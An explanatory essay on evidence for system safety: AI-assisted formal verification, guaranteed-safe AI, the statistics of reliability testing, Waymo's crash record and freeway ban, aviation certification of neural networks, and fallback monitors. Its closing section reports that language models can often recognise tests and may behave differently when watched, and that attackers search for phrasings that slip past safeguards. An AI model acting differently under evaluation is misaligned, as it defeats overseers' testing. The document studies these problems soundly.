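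Other evidence from 2026 suggests that the specification is now the harder part. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment with 21 known bugs in four open-source projects. Each bug broke a rule the program was supposed to follow. In one method, the model Claude Mythos 5 reasoned about whether the code was correct, without using a proof checker. It found all 21 bugs when the researchers gave it the rule, but only eight when it had to work out the rule from the code. With ordinary code review, the same model found 20 bugs when given the rule and 11 when it wasn't.

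Newer models could recall many of the older bugs without seeing the code, so memorisation may have raised these figures. But it can't easily explain the gap between eight and 21, because the bugs were the same in both trials.

The cryptography company Succinct had the same difficulty when it used Claude to formalise a result from a research paper. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that the definitions and theorem statements took more human effort than the proofs. People have to compare the definitions and statements with the paper line by line, and Claude's versions worked but were hard to read. The team spent most of its time revising them.

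One of Succinct's own products, SP1 Hypercube, shows how easily people can overestimate what a proof covers. It runs a program and produces cryptographic evidence that the program ran correctly. In October 2025 Succinct announced a joint effort to verify all of the system's core components. After a bug came to light, Gunton (2026) explained in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that the effort had established strong security properties for only certain parts of the system.

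AI can also look for mistakes in existing code by writing a formal model of it. In September 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads the coding tool Claude Code at Anthropic, said that a couple of short prompts had produced 16 sets of corrections to one of the company's software packages in this way. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) accept that the bugs were real, but point out that finding them doesn't show that the code is correct, because the proofs are about the AI's model, which may differ from the code. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that experts are still needed, but the results of the 21-bug experiment support them.

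Proofs also need maintenance, even when the code stays the same. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes a seven-year-old proof that no longer passes because newer versions of the prover search for proofs differently. Repairing it by hand would have taken several days, so Ochem, an executive at the software company AdaCore, gave the job to an AI agent. AI suits this task because the specification already exists and the prover will reject a bad repair.

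### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want guarantees like these for AI systems themselves. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that proof is the only reliable way to control AI far more capable than people, because no intelligence can do what is mathematically impossible. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) says such a guarantee would need three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. The guarantee may also be an upper limit on the probability of harm.

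As a small example, an AI system decides when to run a pump that adds at most 10 litres a second to a 1,000-litre water tank. A short program between the AI system and the pump reads a level sensor once a second and switches the pump off for the next second if the reading is above 980 litres. The sensor is accurate to within 5 litres.

The specification is that the tank never overflows. If the reading is 980 litres or less, the true level is at most 985, and a second later it is at most 995. If the reading is higher, the pump stays off and the level doesn't rise. So "the level is at most 995 litres" is an invariant, provided it is true at the start. The proof doesn't depend on how the AI makes its decisions, so it holds for a neural network of any size, even one with the goal of flooding the room.

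### Dickson's objection and the replies

The sensor might stick, however, or rain might get into the tank, and then the tank would overflow even though the proof was still valid. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) raises this kind of objection. A proof is about symbols, and it applies to the physical world only as far as the model does. Dickson argues that the most serious dangers from AI involve systems that nobody can model well enough, such as human bodies and societies. Even a good model needs accurate measurements of its starting conditions. And someone who receives a proof about a machine has to inspect the machine as well as check the mathematics.

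Engineers could prove that a DNA synthesis machine's software rejects every sequence on a fixed list. But to prove that the machine never makes anything harmful, they would need a model of what any possible sequence does inside a human body.

Supporters of the approach accept that nobody is likely to predict in detail what an intelligent system will do, but they argue that one can put limits on the system and prove that it stays within them, as with the tank. The model then has much less to cover, since a pump and a sensor are much simpler to model than an AI. But this works only where people can say which actions to block. They can do so for a water level, which a gate can compare with a number, but nobody has a formula that separates harmful advice from helpful advice.

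Another reply is that AI can write ordinary code for a particular task, together with a proof, and the code can then replace the network. For example, nobody had to prove anything about Claude to trust the libraries it proved. This avoids verifying a network, but it can't help with tasks that nobody can specify, such as recognising a pedestrian.

Cheaper proofs therefore remove the old objection that verification costs too much, but not Dickson's objection about models. Engineers already rely on imperfect models of bridges and aircraft, so an imperfect guarantee may still be useful. How useful it is depends on how often the model fails, which can be learned only by observation.

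### Results by late 2026

So far the approach has produced the most results for ordinary software. Besides the 239 proofs, *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) mentions Signal Shot, a Beneficial AI Foundation project that aims to verify a major application from end to end. *Cyber Defence* (Metz) reports that several start-ups are building AI systems to verify software in hours or days instead of years. Clark Barrett, who helped develop Reluplex and is one of Dalrymple's co-authors, co-founded one of them, &Truth. Metz also notes that designers can't foresee everything that will go wrong in use.

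Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, thinks that AI has made formal verification mainstream, but is not reassured to hear that a system is "formally verified", because people use the term to mean very different things. Existing proofs about neural networks cover small networks or tiny changes to particular inputs. Nobody appears to have published the kind of guarantee that Dalrymple and colleagues describe for a general-purpose AI system acting in the physical world.

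## Driverless cars and flight software: how much testing can show

Observation is the main evidence of safety for systems that nobody can specify precisely, such as driverless cars. The strength of this evidence depends on how long the system has run without failing and how rare its failures need to be.

Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This chance falls to 5 per cent when pn reaches ln 20, or about 3. After about

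3/p

trials without a failure, a tester can therefore claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p. For example, 3,000 clean trials support a claim of less than one failure in 1,000. Raising the confidence to 99 per cent takes 4.6/p clean trials. If the system fails once during the test, 95 per cent confidence takes about 4.7/p trials.

The 95 per cent means that a system with a failure rate of p or worse would pass the test at most one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that a system that passes has a 95 per cent chance of being good, because if a factory makes only bad systems, every system that passes is bad.

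The rule also assumes that the trials are a random sample of the conditions the system will meet in use, the system doesn't change, and the tester notices every failure. One of Wolfram's small machines adds 1 correctly to every number up to 62 and fails at 63, so someone testing it in counting order would see 63 trials without a failure.

### Flight software and a billion hours

The best-known requirement for critical equipment on airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is not unreasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a working life of 30 years would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

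By the 3/p rule, showing that software meets this requirement takes 3 × 10⁹ hours of failure-free running, or about 342,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would reduce this to 342 years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a stricter requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a whole ten-hour flight. Software that only just met it would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for a first failure to 114 years.

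Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by a Bayesian method, which starts from an observer's beliefs and updates them with evidence. For an observer with no prior knowledge of the software, t hours of clean running make the chance of another s clean hours

t/(t + s).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the software has a 99 per cent chance of running for another ten hours without one, but only an even chance of running for another 1,000. To have an even chance of lasting another 10⁹ hours, it must first run for 10⁹ hours without a failure, which is about 114,000 years.

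Testers usually fix the bugs they find, which makes a program more reliable, but the remaining bugs can take too long to find. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which a program's failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs after the first fix to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 fixes, but each bug is rarer than the one before, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

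Testing can go faster if a system receives few inputs. If a system gets one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, Butler and Finelli's 1.14 million years shrink to 1.3 years. Flight-control software handles ten or more inputs a second, so its testing can't be sped up this way. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back at their earlier paper and noted that cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt is then whether the simulator is accurate and whether the program that judges the results is right.

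DO-178B, the standard for aircraft software in the 1990s, set no failure rate for software because no method of estimating one was trustworthy enough. Littlewood and Strigini objected that this amounts to requiring a very low failure rate and then accepting evidence that can't establish it. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a passage from the standard's successor, DO-178C, that gives a similar reason for offering no guidance on predicting reliability from development data. Under British guidance for nuclear power stations, by contrast, designers were to assume that safety-critical software fails at least once in 10,000 demands, and to make the rest of the plant safe enough to cope with those failures. About 30,000 demands without a failure are enough to support that figure.

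### Why several versions fail together

Aircraft carry duplicate hardware because separate components rarely fail at the same time. Engineers can try the same approach with software by having three teams each write a program from the same specification, running all three programs at once and using the majority answer.

Suppose each of three versions gives a wrong answer once in a million runs. At one run a second, five weeks of testing without an error would support that figure. If the versions' errors are independent, two versions are wrong on the same run about three times in 10¹² runs, or roughly once in 93 million hours. If the versions are always wrong on the same inputs, three are no better than one, and the system fails about once in 280 hours.

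Experiments suggest that real versions are somewhere in between. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even if the teams never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others. For example, suppose one input in 1,000 is hard, and each version fails on a random half of the hard inputs and on no others. Each version then fails on one input in 2,000. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in four million, but they actually do so on one in 4,000.

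Several versions are still usually better than one, but testing can't show that they are good enough. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 10⁵ hours and fail together once in 10⁷ hours. There would be about a 92 per cent chance of no joint failure in a test lasting 100 years. Assuming that the versions fail independently would then give a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, more than 300 times too low. Ruling out such joint failures requires testing the combined system for as long as one would test a single program.

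### 275 million miles without a death

Matching human drivers is a less strict standard than 10⁻⁹ failures an hour, but deaths are still rare per mile driven. The United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their rate was no higher. This is again 3/p, where p is the death rate per mile. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

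Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. Estimating a rate like that of human drivers to within 20 per cent requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. The same hundred cars would need 400 years to cover that distance. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

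These calculations assume we know nothing about the car except how far it has driven. In practice, engineers have simulations, design reviews and perhaps proofs before a car reaches the road. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference to calculate the value of this evidence.

Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent confident that a car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers, but has no view about how dangerous it is otherwise. To test the claim that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, the method assumes the case least favourable to that claim, which is a 90 per cent chance that the car is exactly 100 times safer and a 10 per cent chance that it is only just worse than a human driver. The method assumes a car that is only just worse because a much worse one would soon be detected when it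 killed someone.

The odds that the car is good are then 9 to 1, and 95 per cent confidence means odds of 19 to 1. Over n miles without a death, the odds grow by a factor of about e^(n × 1.08 × 10⁻⁸), where 1.08 × 10⁻⁸ is the difference between the two death rates per mile. Raising the odds from 9 to 19 takes 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. An assessor who starts with 10 per cent confidence, or odds of 1 to 9, needs 476 million miles.

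Most of the final confidence in the first case comes from the prior evidence. Cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 47 per cent chance of covering 69 million miles without a death, so if the original 90 per cent confidence was too optimistic, the road test would probably not reveal it. The method is also much more demanding once deaths occur. With 43 deaths, it requires 79 billion miles to show a rate 20 per cent below that of human drivers, compared with five billion under Kalra and Paddock's approach.

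The prior confidence needs its own evidence, and a good development process provides less than one might expect. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has produced n ultra-reliable systems in n attempts, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Even after ten successes, there is about an 8 per cent chance that the next attempt will fail.

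### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. This distance doesn't show that Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. Waymo doesn't publish deaths as a separate category because it says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have about three deaths over this distance. Even with no deaths, Waymo would be just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock require for 95 per cent confidence, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. The national rate also includes freeways, country roads and motorcycles, so it is a poor benchmark for taxis on city streets.

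Crashes that injure someone are common enough to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. Waymo's cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer of these crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. The published rates imply about 183 crashes instead of 1,024. With that many crashes, the margin of error from chance is small, and the reduction could range only from about 79 to 85 per cent.

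The comparison depends more on how Waymo calculates the 1,024. It starts with police reports and traffic data for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. For its own cars, it counts every injury crash in which the car hit something or was hit, whoever was at fault, unless the car was parked in a valid parking space. Police reports miss an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes among human drivers, so Waymo raises the human figure to compensate. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74 per cent. However, crashes in which an airbag went off are also down by 82 per cent, with no such correction.

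Waymo made a stronger claim in September 2026, announcing that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries. That number is the difference between an estimate and a count, so "at least" is too strong. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the difference would be about 510.

The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars, so it compares Waymo with the average driver, not with a sober and attentive one in a new car. It also doesn't adjust for the time of day. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered about 50 million of Waymo's miles from 2021 to 2024. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the study found 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes across four markets, though in Austin Waymo's rate was higher than that of human drivers.

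The best evidence about deaths is indirect. Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, or about three instead of 58. The company also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. Cars with so few serious crashes probably kill fewer people too, unless their remaining failures are unusually deadly, such as mistakes at freeway speed.

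### Work zones, patrol cars and other rare conditions

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways without a driver in November 2025. Its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said that on freeways "the edge cases are different" (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). In the spring of 2026, several of its cars drove into freeway work zones. Waymo paused freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June. Its recall report described more than a dozen entries into closed work zones (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

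Waymo resumed freeway rides in July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all its markets (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The company says the encounters on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions. The ban will last until Waymo shows the department that it has corrected the problem.

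Similar problems have occurred on city streets. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 after cars passed school buses that had their red lights flashing, and paused service in Georgia and Texas in May 2026 after cars entered flooded streets.

None of this contradicts the 82 per cent figure, which leaves out freeways and counts only crashes with injuries. Most of the total mileage is ordinary driving, so the total can hide how a car behaves in unusual conditions. If a car met a closed lane once every 50,000 miles, 271 million miles would include about 5,400 such encounters. Even if all of them had gone well, they would only support a claim that the car fails in fewer than one in 1,800 encounters.

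CNN found hundreds of cases in which robotaxis had allegedly made dangerous manoeuvres, according to Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, and Waymo called them largely isolated. Without the number of miles driven and a similar count for human drivers, such a total doesn't show whether the cars are more dangerous than people.

### What a software update does to the record

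Strictly, a clean record is evidence only about the software version that produced it. Waymo's comparison combines all its software releases. The company argues that combining versions is common in vehicle safety research and that recent miles make up a growing share of the total. It relies on a separate review to decide whether each new release is safe.

Zhao and colleagues calculate how much testing a new version needs when the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. They assume an assessor with the same 90 per cent prior confidence as before. If the new version is certainly no worse than the old one, the old version's miles count in full and no further testing is needed. If the assessor is 99 per cent sure that it is no worse, the new version must drive about 19 million miles without a death. At 80 per cent, it must drive about 170 million, more than the old version needed,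 because in the worst case there is a 20 per cent chance that the update made the car more dangerous, and the old version's miles can't reduce that chance.

Even after an update meant to fix a fault, no one can be certain that the system is safe. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix may introduce a new fault, which could do any amount of harm. The California regulator noted that Waymo took corrective action after incidents in May, but similar ones occurred in November. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) concludes that the fixes apparently hadn't fully solved the problem.

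A company can limit the danger by giving a new version to a few cars first. After a million clean miles, the t/(t + s) formula gives a 91 per cent chance that the next 100,000 will be clean too, even with no prior evidence. The company can then add cars as the clean miles accumulate. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes recent work that makes this idea precise by linking each stage of deployment to a conservative prediction for a limited distance ahead.

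### Why aviation's rules don't fit learned weights

Aviation authorities examine how developers wrote and tested software rather than relying on a measured failure rate. Under DO-178C, developers of critical software must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They must also trace all code back to a requirement, so that no code is there without a reason.

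They then measure how much of the code the tests exercise. For the most critical software, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If an alarm sounds when two sensors both read high, this takes three tests: one with both sensors high, one with only the first high, and one with only the second high.

Neither check reveals much about a neural network. Its code is mostly a loop that multiplies and adds, and a single run may execute every line. The behaviour comes from the weights, and no individual weight implements a requirement such as "turn away from the other aircraft". Tests could instead be required to switch every unit both on and off. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units, so at most 600 tests would be enough, but those units allow up to about 2 × 10³⁸ on-off patterns. Passing the tests would give almost no evidence of how the network behaves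 in the patterns they didn't reach.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded by shifting attention from code to data. In its guidance, whose second issue appeared in March 2024, it asks developers to define the conditions in which a network will operate and show that the training and test data cover them. Developers also have to estimate how well the network will do on new data, and check that the version on the aircraft behaves like the one they trained. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, not ones that fly an aircraft alone. In November 2025 EASA formally proposed technical specifications and asked for comments.

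The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have a joint committee for a more detailed standard, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The standard concentrates on networks that learn from labelled examples and don't change after training. It was still a draft when EASA published its proposal.

It is difficult to show that data cover the operating conditions when there are many conditions. Eight conditions, such as light, rain and runway slope, with four levels each, have 65,536 combinations. The 3/p rule also applies to the test data, so a test on 100,000 independent images with no mistakes shows that a network's error rate is below about three in 100,000. That may be enough for a system that advises a pilot, but it is far above 10⁻⁹.

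### A simple monitor that can take over

Engineers can rely on a simpler system for safety instead of certifying the network to the highest standard. The network operates the vehicle while a monitor checks its actions. If they become dangerous, the monitor switches control to a simple backup. ASTM standard F3269 describes such arrangements for aircraft.

A robot tug might move around an airport at up to 10 metres a second. Its learned controller can accelerate it by at most 2 metres per second squared, and its brakes can slow it by at least 5. Ten times a second, a monitor measures the distance to the nearest parked aircraft ahead and applies the brakes if another tenth of a second of full acceleration could leave the tug too little room to stop.

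At 10 metres a second, the tug could travel 1.01 metres in that time and reach 10.2 metres a second. It would then need 10.2²/(2 × 5), or 10.4 metres, to stop. The monitor therefore brakes if the distance is below about 11.4 metres. If the distance is greater, the tug will still be able to stop at the next check, whatever the controller does in between. "The tug can still stop in time" is an invariant, like the limit on the water level in the tank.

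A monitor like this also avoids part of the problem with multiple versions. Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby considered a complex system backed up by a simple one that may be perfect. Suppose testing shows that the tug's controller heads into danger less than once in 10,000 hours, and an assessor is 99 per cent confident that the monitor has no faults. The chance of a collision in any hour is then at most 1/10,000 × 1/100, or one in a million. The two figures can be multiplied because whether the monitor has a fault doesn't depend on how hard the current situation is. But the assessor's doubts about the two systems also have to be unrelated, and they may not be if both systems follow the same mistaken specification.

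The proof assumes that the monitor knows the distance. If a neural network estimates that distance from camera images, the proof covers the arithmetic but not the measurement, and the monitor will miss any parked aircraft that the network misses. The backup also needs a safe action to take. A tug can stop, but an aircraft in flight can't, and a car that stops in a freeway lane creates a new danger. A simple monitor also can't check for a hazard that nobody can define precisely, such as a lane closed only by a row of cones and a worker with a flag.

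Even the monitor's own record can be hard to interpret. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, nobody can observe whether there would have been one otherwise, so engineers have to simulate what would have happened without the braking. Salako and Muhammad also show that logs can mislead if they record only that a monitor was wrong, and not whether it braked needlessly or failed to brake. Assessors may end up far too confident even when they try to use such logs cautiously.

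### General-purpose models

A language model that answers questions, writes code and operates computers has no agreed distribution of inputs from which to draw a random test. Developers can sample from records of past use, but people ask for different things as models gain new abilities. Testing a model on a million ordinary conversations provides little evidence of what will happen once the same model can send emails and spend money.

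Even with a perfect sample, a million tests without a failure only support a failure rate below three in a million. For a model that handles a billion requests a day, that still allows up to 3,000 failures a day. Testers also have to recognise failures, and the person or model grading a piece of code may miss a subtle security hole.

Some users search for failures on purpose. If one phrasing in a billion gets past a safeguard, random tests will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time and publish it. The failure rate in use then depends on how hard people search, which random tests don't measure.

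A model may also behave differently when it is tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected the conditions of an emissions test and reduced pollution only then, so more laboratory tests of the same kind would never have revealed their higher emissions on the road. Safety reports from AI developers and outside evaluators in 2026 describe models that can often distinguish tests from real use, and that sometimes write in their reasoning that they are probably being tested. These reports don't show that models behave worse outside tests. But if a model does, no number of successful trials in tests it can recognise will reveal the problem, because those trials don't cover the conditions in which it occurs.

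Developers try to make tests more realistic. Some also look for the internal activity that occurs when a model recognises a test, suppress it, and check whether the model's behaviour gets worse. This works only for the signals they have found. Deducing the rate of rare failures from the weights would avoid the need for a convincing test, but researchers can't yet do this reliably even for trained networks with a few hundred parameters.

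Real use provides trials under the right conditions, and developers can release a model to a few users first, as with a new version of a car's software. But they can count a failure only after it has happened to someone, and some damage may go unnoticed. The record also loses much of its value whenever they replace the model, which many do several times a year.
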